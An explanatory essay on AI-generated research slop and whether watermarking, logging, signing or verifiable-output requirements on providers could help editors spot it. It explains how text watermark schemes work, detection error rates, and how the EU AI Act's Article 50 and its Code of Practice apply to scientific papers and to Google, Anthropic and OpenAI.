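# Whether provenance or verifiable-output requirements on frontier AI models could help identify AI-generated research slop

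## Research slop and what tracing a text to a model can show

Research slop is scientific writing of little value that people produce with little effort using AI. It reaches journals, conferences and preprint servers (public archives where researchers post papers before peer review) in quantities that editors and volunteer moderators struggle to read. Some proposed remedies would give part of the work to providers, the companies that run AI models for users. A provider could mark the text its models write, keep a record of it that journals can search, or sign it. Each would supply provenance, meaning evidence of where a text came from and how it was produced. A provider could also supply verifiable output, which is a result that comes with something others can check, such as a formal proof or code and data they can rerun. Whether any of this would help an editor identify slop depends first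 on what counts as slop, because a paper written with AI can still have value.

### What counts as slop

The word "slop" comes from complaints about AI content in general. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) starts from the Oxford dictionary's definition, which covers material made with a language model that people often view as low-quality, inaccurate or unwanted. Because "unwanted" can't be measured directly, the study also collected definitions from 19 people in fields such as journalism, linguistics and philosophy. Kommers, Duede and colleagues (2026), in *Why Slop Matters*, propose three typical features. Slop looks competent in a way that would take real skill without AI but has little substance, it takes almost no effort to make, and it can be made in bulk. They also think that no sharp boundary separates slop from everything else, which would make a test for slop hard to build.

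*Science or Slop?* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a narrower definition for scientific papers, locating the problem in the reasoning that is supposed to connect a paper's parts. Each part looks plausible alone, but the paper cites earlier work without relating it to anything, or presents a table that no other section uses. This definition doesn't consider how much effort a paper took or who or what wrote it, and papers written by people show the same faults. Reviewers for ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, tended to give lower ratings to submissions with more of these faults, including in years before chatbots were widely used. So bad reasoning alone doesn't make a paper research slop. The low effort involved also matters, because it lets a few people produce so much slop.

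A typical piece of research slop fills in a template using a public health dataset. One such dataset, the US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), combines interviews, physical examinations and laboratory tests on around 10,000 people every two years. *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries* examines papers based on it. *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity* gives the usual template: the association of predictor A with outcome B in population C. With 100 predictors and 100 outcomes, 10,000 such papers are possible. At the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, about 500 would report a link even if no real link existed. Barnett and Spick (2026), in *Research integrity is locked into an arms race with agentic AI slop*, showed that producing a plausible "new" paper now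 takes 30 minutes and needs no person to think of the hypothesis or interpret the result. They estimate that for some datasets, mass-produced papers outnumber legitimate ones by ten to one.

Fabricated research is different because it reports work that never happened. Raphael Wimmer, a computer scientist at the University of Regensburg, used an OpenAI writing tool to write up an experiment he had not performed in 54 seconds, according to a *Nature* article quoted in *Flooded Zones Part 1* (2026), a blog post on the flood of AI papers. Fabrication is older than chatbots. Paper mills, which sell manuscripts to researchers who want publications, came to light in the 2010s, and *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* cites an estimate of more than 400,000 suspected mill papers over 20 years. The *Nature* article counts both fake and low-quality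 papers as slop, and a fake that takes a minute to make can certainly be produced just as easily. But the two call for different checks. Asking for the raw data would expose Wimmer's imaginary experiment, whereas a researcher who wrote a formulaic NHANES paper could hand over real data and working code.

Researchers often use AI to polish honest work, as Oh and colleagues did in their article. They disclose that they used Claude and ChatGPT to edit it for grammar, clarity and concision, and sometimes to draft passages that they then edited. They ran the experiments and take responsibility for the text.

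AI can also do most of the work in good research. If a mathematician gives a model an open problem and a proof-checking program confirms every step of the model's proof, the theorem is true even though the model did nearly all the work. Avasthi (2026), a critic of arXiv's recent restrictions, similarly argues that a laboratory researcher whose AI agents run analyses overnight can get from one question to the next in days instead of months, and that this remains human science because people choose the questions.

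A flawless detector of AI text would probably flag the NHANES paper, Wimmer's fake, the model's proof, and at least some passages of the article by Oh and colleagues. Most of the difficulty with using provenance to remedy slop comes from this.

### The growth of arXiv

The volume of submissions makes the matter pressing, and the clearest figures come from arXiv, the largest preprint server. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), a post on arXiv's blog, reports that monthly submissions doubled from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then nearly doubled again in just two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five papers. October set another record, with 42,152 submissions, even though a limit on submissions per author had just come into force, according to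 Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

These totals don't measure slop alone, because AI tools also speed up honest research, and arXiv permits their use if authors disclose it and the paper meets its standards. However, arXiv staff say that many submissions fall short of those requirements. Gault (2026), reporting for 404 Media, quotes their complaints about "thin papers of narrow scope", about several papers drawn from a single study, and about a marked increase in dense AI-written papers. Singh (2025), an ethnographer who interviewed Ginsparg, reports that arXiv's rejection rate was low and stable for years and has climbed sharply since 2023. That increase would be hard to explain if the extra papers were simply good work done faster.

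Moderators can also no longer rely on skimming a paper to see whether its author knows the field, and careful prose is now little evidence of careful work. Ginsparg's son demonstrated this to him by asking a chatbot how to publicise a new theory of the universe. In under five minutes they had a professional-looking paper with figures and references but no technical content. Anna Wexler, who edits a bioethics journal, similarly said in Marketplace's *Academic journals are flooded with AI submissions* (2026) that AI gives articles a sheen, "but the underlying argument isn't quite there". Some authors do leave obvious traces. CERN Courier (2026) lists citations to papers that don't exist and stray comments from the model, such as an instruction to fill in the real numbers. These mostly identify careless authors, because anyone who reads the draft once before submitting can delete them.

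### Four questions that people run together

When an editor asks whether a paper is "AI-generated", the question could mean any of the following:

1. Was a model involved in the text?
2. Which model was it?
3. How much of the work did it do?
4. Is the work sound?

Provenance evidence is best at showing whether a model was involved in writing a text. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes the watermark as a way to determine how likely it is that Claude, the company's model, was involved. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) notes, as Anthropic itself acknowledges, that the watermark records involvement rather than authorship, so a text that a person wrote and Claude edited carries it too.

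A positive result also shows at least which provider's model was involved, because each provider tests for its own mark. A negative result is much less informative. Text without Claude's mark could still have come from another company's model, or from Claude and been rewritten since. To rule out AI involvement, an editor would need a working test for every model an author might have used, including models that don't mark their text.

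It is harder to show how much of the work the model did. *Beyond AI-Generated Labels* (2026) points out that a lightly edited AI draft may still trigger detection and get the whole text labelled as AI-generated, while a heavily rewritten passage may escape. Even a perfect measure of the share of AI wording would not show how much of the research the model did, because the wording is only one part of the work. A paper would be fully marked if a researcher spent two years on an experiment and let a model write it up, but unmarked if a model chose the hypothesis and ran the analysis and the researcher typed up the results by hand. Avasthi's own essay, a mild case of this mismatch, opens by disclosing that Claude organised the author's grievances and ideas into a post, which the author then argued over and revised. Records of the working session could show more than the finished text does, provided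 that the author worked somewhere that kept them.

Provenance doesn't directly show whether a paper is sound. *Flooded Zones Part 1* notes that neither a flag from an AI detector nor a human author determines whether a paper is right. Provenance marks could still be correlated with slop. Suppose nine in ten slop papers carry a mark and only three in ten good papers do. Then finding a mark triples the odds that a paper is slop, and a moderator with a long queue would reasonably read the marked papers more closely. But if eight in ten good papers also carry one, because most honest authors now polish their prose with AI, the odds rise by only an eighth. How useful provenance is for finding slop therefore depends heavily on how often honest researchers use AI to write, and it will probably become less useful as more of them do.

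### Tokens, entropy and error rates

Nearly all the technical proposals depend on how a language model produces text. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose the text so far is "The two estimates were", and the model gives "similar" a probability of 0.5, "consistent" 0.3 and "close" 0.2. The software draws a random number between 0 and 1. It writes "similar" if the number is below 0.5, "consistent" if it is between 0.5 and 0.8, and "close" if it is higher. It adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the process. A watermark exploits the fact that any of the three words would have fit.

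Entropy measures the slack, that is, how much free choice the model has over the next token. The formula multiplies each token's probability $p$ by the base-2 logarithm of $p$, adds up the results and reverses the sign:

$$H = -\sum p \log_2 p$$

A choice between two equally likely tokens has an entropy of 1 bit, and the choice among the three words above has about 1.5 bits. After "the United States of", a model might give "America" a probability of 0.99 and some other token the remaining 0.01. The entropy is then about 0.08 bits, because the next token is almost certain. Entropy also tends to be low in computer code and short factual answers, which is why Nemecek and colleagues describe the watermark signal there as faint or absent.

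Evaluating any test for AI text, with or without a watermark, requires two numbers. The false-positive rate is the share of unmarked or human-written texts that the test flags. The detection rate is the share of marked or AI-written texts that it flags. Oh and colleagues matched 390 papers by AI systems with 390 by people and tested them with Binoculars, a detector based on how predictable the wording is to language models. They set its threshold so that it flagged 5% of the human papers, or about 20. At that setting it caught 24% of the AI papers, or about 93. A looser threshold would flag more papers of both kinds, so a detection rate means little without the corresponding false-positive rate.

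Other ways of reporting accuracy can make a test look better than it is. Oh and colleagues also built a score from their own measures of broken reasoning. Given an AI paper and its human counterpart, the score identified the AI paper 85.9% of the time. At a 5% false-positive rate, it identified only 27% of the AI papers. The 27% figure is closer to an editor's situation, because an editor has no matched paper to compare a submission with.

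### The positions

Public debate tends to put several of these methods under one name. Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watermarking*, who examined 43 bills and laws on the subject, object that people use "AI watermarking" for watermarks, metadata tags and after-the-fact detectors alike. The methods rely on different evidence and fail in different ways. There are five main positions on what to do about slop:

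- Mark the text: providers build a text watermark into their models' output, a statistical pattern in the word choices that a detector can test for if it holds the right key, the secret number that fixes the pattern.
- Log it: providers store what their models write, and journals compare suspicious passages with the stored record.
- Sign it: providers attach a cryptographic signature that shows who issued an output and that nobody has altered it since, so that honest authors can document how they worked.
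- Detect it without the provider: journals run a post-hoc detector, a classifier that judges from style alone whether a text is AI-written.
- Check the work itself: journals set aside the question of who or what wrote a paper and ask for proofs, code and data that others can test.

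## How text watermarks work and the case for requiring them

A text watermark is part of the wording, so it stays with a passage that an author copies from a chat window into a manuscript. In *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Anthropic expects its mark to survive copying and pasting, and possibly some editing. A label in a file's metadata is more fragile because converting or re-saving the file can remove it.

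According to Anthropic, watermarking produces no extra tokens, so the price stays the same, and it has a negligible effect on speed. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a watermark built at Meta, reports a sampling overhead of at most 0.3%. Neither Anthropic's watermark nor its key contains anything about the user, so an editor could learn that Claude probably had a part in a submission without learning whose account it came from. The watermark attaches only to words the model chose, so if a researcher asks Claude to fix grammar and punctuation, there may be too few changes for the test to detect.

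Unlike a post-hoc detector, a watermark test doesn't depend on style, which is its main advantage. Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023), in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, argue that judging by style will become hopeless as models write more like people. They also point to false accusations against students, which fall more often on people writing in a second language. A researcher who writes stiff English may sound like a chatbot, but her word choices have no connection to a secret key she has never seen. A provider can calculate in advance how often such choices would match the watermark by chance, although Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*, found that the actual rate is higher for some keys and some kinds of text.

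The reason to make watermarking compulsory is that a provider that does it alone takes a commercial risk. Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again* quotes an August 2024 *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had a method for detecting essays and research papers written with ChatGPT but hadn't released it, though it had been ready for about a year. When OpenAI surveyed ChatGPT users in April 2023, almost three in ten expected to cut back on the chatbot if its text carried a watermark and a competitor's text had none. Willison (2024), a software developer, discussed the survey and concluded that watermarking put a company at a disadvantage and didn't work, since a determined cheat could switch to another company's model.

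A rule that binds every provider removes the disadvantage. It also weakens the second half of Willison's argument, because users have fewer unmarked services to switch to, though open-weight models remain. OpenAI eventually extended its provenance work to text in October 2026, citing compliance with EU law as the reason in its update to *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). Brookings' *Detecting AI fingerprints* sets such measures the modest goal of making evasion hard enough that people can identify most AI-generated content. That might be enough for a preprint server, where moderators mainly need help deciding what to read first.

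### Replacing the dice with a key

When a model picks its next token, the software ordinarily draws a random number and then discards it. A watermark replaces that number with one that someone can recompute later. Raschka explains in *Claude text watermarking* that the software combines a secret key with the last few tokens to get a seed, uses the seed to give every candidate token a random-looking score, and favours candidates with good scores.

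Anthropic compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of a die. The moves are as unpredictable as with a die, but someone who knows pi and has a list of the moves can tell that they came from its digits.

For each token in a submission, the detector recomputes the scores from the key and the tokens just before it. It then checks whether the text scores better than chance would explain. This requires the text and the key, but not the model or the prompt, which a journal wouldn't have. The four schemes below differ in how they use the scores to choose each token.

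### The green list

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, published the simplest of them. Before each token, the software does three things:

1. It computes a seed from the previous token and the key.
2. It uses the seed to split the whole vocabulary at random into a green half and a red half.
3. It raises the probability of every green token, then picks one at random as usual.

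The split depends on the previous token, so a word can be green after "the" and red after "a".

In the strictest version, the model may write only green tokens. Someone writing without the key picks a green token about half the time, so the chance of 16 in a row is 1 in 65,536. But the strict version fails when only one word is right. "Barack" is almost always followed by "Obama", yet half the time "Obama" would be red and the model could not write it.

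Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore developed a soft version. It adds a constant, $\delta$, to each green token's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. This multiplies the token's weight by $e^\delta$, and the software then rescales all the weights to add up to 1. With $\delta = 2$, the multiplier is about 7.4. If two words are equally likely and only one is green, the model writes the green one 88% of the time. The model still usually writes a near-certain word when it is red. If "America" has a probability of 0.99 and is red, and the only alternative is green, the model writes "America" 93% of the time.

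To test a text of $T$ tokens, the detector counts the green ones, $G$, and computes

$$z = \frac{G - T/2}{\sqrt{T/4}}$$

The numerator is how far the count exceeds the half expected by chance, and the denominator is the standard deviation of that count. If each token were an independent coin toss, a threshold of $z = 4$ would wrongly flag about 3 unwatermarked texts in 100,000.

A watermark can give a clear result even when the context forces nearly two-thirds of the words. Suppose a passage has 200 tokens, and the model had a free choice at 70 of them and wrote a green token 90% of the time, which gives 63. The context forced the other 130, and half of those would be green by chance, which gives 65. The total is 128 green tokens, compared with the 100 expected in unmarked text. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{50}$, or about 7.1, so $z$ is about 4.0. An unmarked text would score that high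 with a probability of about 0.00004.

The result depends heavily on the number of free choices. With 35 instead of 70, the expected count falls to 114, $z$ falls to 2.0, and about 1 unmarked text in 40 would score at least as high. The passage would have to be four times as long to bring $z$ back to 4.0, because at a fixed share of free choices $z$ grows only with the square root of the length. This is a particular problem for technical prose.

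Kirchenbauer and colleagues first tested their watermark on easier material, about 500 passages of 200 tokens that a small model wrote from news-like prompts. The passages averaged 159.5 green tokens, for a $z$ of about 8.4, and the detector caught 98.4% of the passages at the threshold of 4. It missed none of the 375 passages with the highest entropy. Most of the passages it missed had low entropy, typically ones where the model had reproduced memorised text.

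### Aaronson's Gumbel scheme

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed a different method in 2022, known as the Gumbel scheme after a probability distribution used in an equivalent version of it. The software leaves the model's probabilities as they are. It computes a number $u$ between 0 and 1 for every candidate token from the key and the preceding text, and writes the token with the largest value of

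$$u^{1/p}$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave the token.

In the earlier example, "similar" has a probability of 0.5, "consistent" 0.3 and "close" 0.2. Suppose the key gives them $u$ values of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.7. Then "similar" scores $0.6^2 = 0.36$, "consistent" scores $0.9^{3.33} \approx 0.70$, and "close" scores $0.7^5 \approx 0.17$. The model writes "consistent", which has the highest score. A low probability means a large exponent, which shrinks the score, so an unlikely word is chosen only if its $u$ is very close to 1.

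This rule chooses each token with exactly the probability the model gives it. The token with the largest $u^{1/p}$ is also the one with the smallest $-\ln(u)/p$. If $u$ is random, that quantity behaves like the waiting time for an alarm that goes off at random at an average rate of $p$. When several such alarms run at once, each one's chance of going off first is its share of the total rate. Here the rates are the model's probabilities, which add up to 1, so each token's share is its own probability, and "similar" is chosen half the time.

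The detector recomputes $u$ for each token that actually appears in the text and adds up

$$S = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln(1-u_t)$$

In unmarked text, each token contributes 1 on average. In marked text, a word the model was certain to write also contributes 1 on average, because the model would have chosen it whatever the value of $u$. An even choice between two words contributes 1.5 on average, and a choice among ten equally likely words contributes 2.9. The total for unmarked text follows a known curve (a gamma distribution), as Sander and colleagues explain, so the provider can calculate a threshold for whatever false-positive rate it wants.

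Because the key and the preceding text fully determine each choice in this scheme, the same prompt always gets the same answer, and a model that repeats a phrase can get stuck in a loop. Sander and colleagues switch randomly between two keys, which restores some variety but makes the watermark slightly harder to detect.

### SynthID-Text's tournament

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) introduced Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which Google uses in Gemini and Anthropic has adapted for Claude. SynthID-Text chooses words by a knockout tournament. For each round, the key and the preceding tokens (four, according to Dao and colleagues) determine whether each word scores 0 or 1.

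A two-round tournament needs four entrants. The software draws them from the model's own probabilities, so a likely word can enter more than once. Suppose the draw is "similar", "close", "consistent" and "similar" again, and the key has produced these scores:

| Word | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| similar | 0 | 1 |
| consistent | 1 | 1 |
| close | 1 | 0 |

In the first round, "close" beats the first "similar", and "consistent" beats the second. In the final, "consistent" beats "close" 1 to 0, so the model writes "consistent". A tie would be broken at random.

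The winner has scores of 1 and 1. Words that win tournaments tend to have high scores, whereas a person writing without the key picks words whose scores average about one half. The simplest detector averages the scores across all tokens and all tournament rounds. If "America" fills all four places in the draw, it wins whatever its scores are, and that token carries no watermark. Real tournaments have many more than two rounds. Dathathri and colleagues used 30, which would require about a billion entrants for each word. No computer could draw that many, so the software calculates the outcome directly.

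Schneier (2024), in *Watermark for LLM-Generated Text*, thought the scheme looked "pretty good" and noted that the detector can work on as few as 200 tokens.

### textGrain's entropy budget

OpenAI's textGrain limits how much of each choice the key can settle. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, describe the procedure. For each token, the software:

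1. sorts the vocabulary into blocks at random, using the key and the preceding text;
2. fills a table with random numbers, called costs, with one row for each block and several columns, and selects a column;
3. moves probability towards the blocks with favourable costs in that column;
4. draws a token from the adjusted probabilities with ordinary, unrecorded randomness.

There are two limits on the third step. Averaged over the columns, every block must keep the probability that the model gave it. And the shift must stay within an entropy budget,

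$$I \le \beta H$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the model's choice, $I$ is how much of that entropy disappears, on average, once the column is known, and $\beta$ is a fraction that the provider sets. At $\beta = 0$ there is no watermark.

In the simplest case, the model has an even choice between two words, which is 1 bit of entropy, and the table has two blocks and two columns. With $\beta = 0.5$, the key may remove half a bit, which is enough to tilt the choice from 50:50 to about 89:11. The column determines which word is favoured, but the model can still write either. If a user asks the same question twice, the answers will usually differ, which they never would under Aaronson's original rule.

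The detector looks up each word's cost, converts it to a percentile, and adds up the percentiles using the same logarithmic formula as Aaronson's scheme.

Preserving this variety limits how much evidence a watermark can leave. *TextSeal2* (2026), a successor to Meta's scheme, includes a proof that no watermark of this type can yield more evidence per token than the entropy it removes. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee proved that textGrain, in its default configuration, is harder to detect than Aaronson's scheme in long texts where the model is nearly always sure of the next word. In an unedited text of 10,000 tokens, Aaronson's mark is detectable if the model's chance of departing from its favourite word is well above roughly 0.01%, while textGrain needs that chance to be well above roughly 1%. These thresholds are order-of-magnitude estimates for very long texts, and the gap doesn't show up on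 ordinary passages. Dao and colleagues rebuilt textGrain from OpenAI's technical report and tested marked passages of 1,000 tokens at a nominal false-positive rate of 1%. The detector caught 99.9% of them, compared with 99.8% for the green list, 98.6% for Aaronson's scheme and 97.8% for SynthID-Text's averaging detector. Part of the difference comes from the different models that wrote the passages, and all four marks are easy to find in long, unedited text.

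### Distortion-free and undetectable watermarks

Aaronson's scheme, SynthID-Text and textGrain all aim to be distortion-free. *TIDEmark* (2026), which extends watermarking to another type of language model, gives the definition as

$$\mathbb{E}_S[P_{X|S}] = p$$

Here $S$ stands for the random-looking numbers that come from the key, $P_{X|S}$ for the chance of each token once those numbers are fixed, and $p$ for the model's original probabilities. Averaged over all the numbers the key might have produced, every token is exactly as likely as it was without the watermark. Goedecke, who writes about software, gives the example of Claude assigning an 80% probability to "overcast" and 20% to "grey". Readers will see "grey" 20% of the time with or without the watermark.

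The green list doesn't have this property. When "America" has a probability of 0.99 and there is one alternative, the list sometimes raises the probability of "America", sometimes raises that of the alternative, and half the time leaves both unchanged. With $\delta = 2$, the alternative appears 2.3% of the time on average instead of 1%. If the alternative is an error, the watermark has more than doubled the error rate at that point. The effect is smallest when only one token is possible or the options are equally likely, and larger in between.

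A scheme can pass this test for single tokens and still distort a whole answer. If the same few words appear twice in an answer, the key produces the same numbers both times and pushes the model towards the same next word. Sander and colleagues describe a fix from the SynthID-Text paper, in which the software applies the watermark only the first time each run of words appears and samples normally after that. Any given answer is then as likely as it would be from the unmarked model. Someone who collected many answers to the same question might still notice that they were too alike.

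Christ and colleagues introduced a stricter standard, called undetectability. A watermark is undetectable if nobody without the key can tell the marked model from the unmarked one in any feasible amount of computing time, even by asking as many questions as they like and basing each one on earlier answers. The key holder can still find the mark. The key has to be secret, since a test that anyone could run would also tell the two models apart. Aaronson's scheme does not meet this standard because its guarantee lasts only until two answers share a long enough stretch of text.

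Christ and colleagues showed how to make a watermark that users can't detect without the key. Their software writes the start of each answer with ordinary randomness and tracks how improbable the chosen words are. Once the opening is unpredictable enough, the software uses it and the key to generate the random numbers that mark the rest. Two answers to the same question will almost certainly have different openings, so they don't share random numbers. The proof assumes only that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist, and most of modern cryptography relies on the same assumption. Users could never observe any loss of quality, because that would amount to detecting the mark.

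### Tests of output quality

In the largest test of whether people notice a watermark, Dathathri and colleagues sent part of Gemini's live traffic to a model with the SynthID-Text watermark and the rest to the same model without it. They then compared how often users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Over nearly 20 million responses, the thumbs-up rates differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rates by 0.02%, and neither difference was statistically significant. In a separate controlled study, raters who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side also saw no difference in quality.

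The live test has some strengths. Users were asking about things they cared about and didn't know which version they had, and there were so many responses that even a small drop in satisfaction should have shown up. But thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are a crude measure. Few users give them, and those who do may be rating how helpful the answer was rather than how well it was worded.

Sander and colleagues at Meta also found no perceptible difference between watermarked and unwatermarked text in 6,000 comparisons across five languages, and their watermark preserved the model's accuracy on 12 benchmarks. The benchmark results are probably the more relevant evidence for scientific writing, where the worry is that a watermark might introduce errors. Anthropic says its internal testing found no effect on the content, creativity or readability of Claude's text, but it gives no figures.

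Writers have objected anyway. 404 Media's *Anthropic's Text Watermarking Proves AI Companies Do Not Care at All* complains that the judges in such studies were data scientists or people who ask AI to write for them, rather than people who care about reading and writing. This is a fair criticism of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and a blind comparison by professional editors would answer it better than another 20 million ratings. Daring Fireball's *Anthropic's 'Watermark' Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026) goes further, calling it unacceptable for a tool to give up "an iota" of clarity or quality to hide clues in the text.

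I think that objection holds against the green list, which makes some worse words more likely. It is much weaker against a distortion-free scheme, because the unmarked model was already choosing between "overcast" and "grey" at random and so didn't always give the writer the best word.

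## What the law requires and which models now mark their text

Anthropic and OpenAI both say they began marking text to comply with the European Union's AI Act. Article 50 of the Act puts one duty on the providers that generate text and another on some of the people who publish it. These duties cover scientific papers unevenly and were not written with research slop in mind.

### Marking and labelling

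Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers to mark generated text in a machine-readable format, so that others can detect that it is artificial (quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, Jarovsky, 2026). The method must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". The article doesn't specify a method. According to *How AI Text Watermarks Work and Where Major Providers Stand* (Hamamoto, 2026), the Act's preamble lists watermarks along with metadata, cryptographic proofs, logs and fingerprints. A company could therefore, in principle, comply without a watermark.

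Providers don't have to mark output when the system only helps with standard editing or doesn't substantially alter the user's input. The European Commission has published guidelines on what these exemptions cover. Paul, Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives grammar and spell-checking as examples of standard editing. The guidelines also exclude source code, image captions, data labels, single words and machine-to-machine messages.

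Article 50(4) requires deployers, the Act's term for those who use an AI system, to label text that they generate or alter with AI and publish to inform the public on a matter of public interest. A provider's hidden watermark doesn't satisfy this requirement. No label is needed if a person has reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it, and someone takes responsibility for it.

Under the guidelines, that exception applies only if the reviewer has relevant competence and does more than a spell-check or a cursory sign-off. Stephenson Harwood, another law firm, adds that the exception no longer applies if AI makes any material change after the sign-off, so an author who checks a draft carefully and then has a chatbot rework the discussion section would have to check it again.

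### Whether the duties cover a scientific paper

The marking duty applies to a system's output whatever the user does with it, so it covers most of the prose in an AI-written paper. If a researcher asks a chatbot for an introduction and a discussion section, the provider has to mark both. It doesn't have to mark the analysis script, the figure captions or punctuation corrections. The EU's code of practice also exempts text of less than 200 tokens (about 150 words) from watermarking, so a short abstract requested separately wouldn't need a watermark.

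Translation is a harder case because it replaces every word but is supposed to keep the meaning. The Act's wording doesn't clearly settle whether that substantially alters the input. Anthropic marks translations anyway, since Claude chooses every word of them. A researcher who writes a paper in Japanese and has Claude translate it into English will therefore submit a paper watermarked throughout.

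Whether a paper needs a visible label depends on its subject and purpose. Under the guidelines, "public interest" is a broad category that includes public health, the environment and scientific developments open to public debate. A paper claiming that a common food additive causes cancer could well qualify, while one on an obscure lemma in algebra probably doesn't. Many specialists could also argue that they wrote their papers for colleagues and not to inform the public. The guidelines give some support to that argument, because the publisher's purpose can count as well as the content.

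Even when the subject qualifies, the exception for human review would exempt most honest authors. A researcher who lets a model draft a paper on air pollution, checks every claim and takes responsibility for the result does not seem to have to label it, but someone who uploads fifty such papers without reading them does. In principle, the labelling duty corresponds to slop much more closely than the marking duty does, because it depends on whether a competent person reviewed the text.

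The person who has to apply the label is the same person who skipped the review. An author who never read the paper can claim to have reviewed it, and a regulator would have to show that the review didn't happen. Deployers who sign the EU's code promise to keep documented review workflows, but a person mass-producing papers has little reason to sign. The provider's mark is more useful to a journal editor than the label because it doesn't rely on the author's honesty.

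### The Code of Practice and the guidelines

The Act specifies little about methods, so most of the practical detail is in the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, which the Commission published on 10 June 2026. Signing is voluntary, and around 190 organisations had signed by 31 July. Companies that don't sign must still comply with Article 50 and show that their own measures are adequate. Paul, Weiss expects them to face closer scrutiny and more requests for information.

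The Code generally requires two kinds of mark on each output, usually signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. Free-form text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the Code also requires low error rates across different kinds and lengths of text, and marks that withstand paraphrasing and deliberate removal attempts. These requirements are demanding for a text watermark, and according to the Code, no single technique currently satisfies the Act.

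Its rules on detection matter most to journals. Signatories must let users, authorities and others check whether their system produced a piece of content, and the results must be easy to understand. The check must generally be free, and regulators, the media, fact-checkers, researchers and civil society groups must always have free and unrestricted access. Detection services must also have a policy of not retaining submitted content. Without one, an editor could hardly upload a confidential manuscript to a company that trains language models.

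By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make their detectors interoperable, so that an editor no longer has to query each company separately. The Code's suggestions include a service that routes a query to the right provider, a readable signpost in the text that names the provider, and a detector that several companies share.

The guidelines interpret Article 50 itself and, like the Code, aren't binding. The European Commission approved their content on 20 July 2026. Its covering document, *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), postponed formal adoption until the guidelines had been translated into all the EU's languages, and said they would apply only once adopted.

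### The August and December deadlines

The marking duty took effect on 2 August 2026 for systems that reached the market from that date. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, gave providers of existing systems until 2 December. The later deadline mattered for text because most of the AI systems in use that autumn were already on sale in the summer.

Jarovsky confirms that the grace period expired at the December deadline without another extension, and that providers of older systems must now mark their output. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies.

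Enforcement is at an early stage. 凤凰网's *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes Poland's AI office, which began work on 28 October, as the first national enforcement body in the EU to begin operating. The office can inspect companies, order them to fix violations or stop using a system, and impose fines. According to the report, the EU was still drafting common technical standards for marking and detailed rules for interoperable detection. Providers therefore had to meet the 2 December deadline before they knew exactly what standard regulators would hold them to.

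The deadline changed what Anthropic marks. A list it published before 10 November showed four older models (Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5) with signed metadata for files but no text watermark. By early December, Anthropic listed text watermarks for all four and for Opus 3, a model from 2024.

### Google, Anthropic and OpenAI

All three companies have signed the Code, but they differ in how much of their text they mark and in who can test for the mark.

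| | Google | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | SynthID-Text | A version of SynthID-Text | textGrain |
| Text marked by default | Gemini, since 2024 | Supported Claude models, worldwide | ChatGPT and Codex, in the EU only |
| Terms for developers | Open-source code for marking their own models | Marked through the API and cloud partners | Off in the API unless the developer turns it on |
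| Text detector | Open-source code, which needs the key that marked the text | Private preview for eligible organisations | Approved researchers and expert organisations |

Google began watermarking Gemini's text two years before the law required it. It has also open-sourced its watermarking software, SynthID-Text, which includes a detector that labels text as watermarked, not watermarked or uncertain. However, an editor can't use the detector to find Gemini's text, because doing so requires Google's own key.

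Anthropic has the broadest coverage of the three. Its December list has 19 models, and the mark applies in the Claude apps, in the coding tool Claude Code and through the API, which lets developers' software call the model directly. It also applies through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that users can't turn it off. Anthropic says it marks text worldwide because it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit the watermark by region. It is still evaluating other approaches, so worldwide marking may not be permanent.

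Anthropic warns that text from six of the older models may not reliably carry the watermark if someone changes the temperature, top_p or top_k setting. Temperature controls how strongly the software favours likely tokens, and the other two settings exclude unlikely tokens. Programmers routinely adjust these settings, so a model that watermarks its text can produce unmarked text even when nobody is trying to evade detection.

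OpenAI has taken a narrower approach. Its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, published on 5 October 2026, describes text watermarking and detection as early technologies with significant limitations and says the company will introduce them in phases. ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, were to start marking text for eligible EU users on all plans over the following weeks. Hamamoto checked on 6 November and could not confirm that the mark had reached individual users. Developers anywhere can turn on marking for selected models in the API, but it is off by default, even for developers in the EU.

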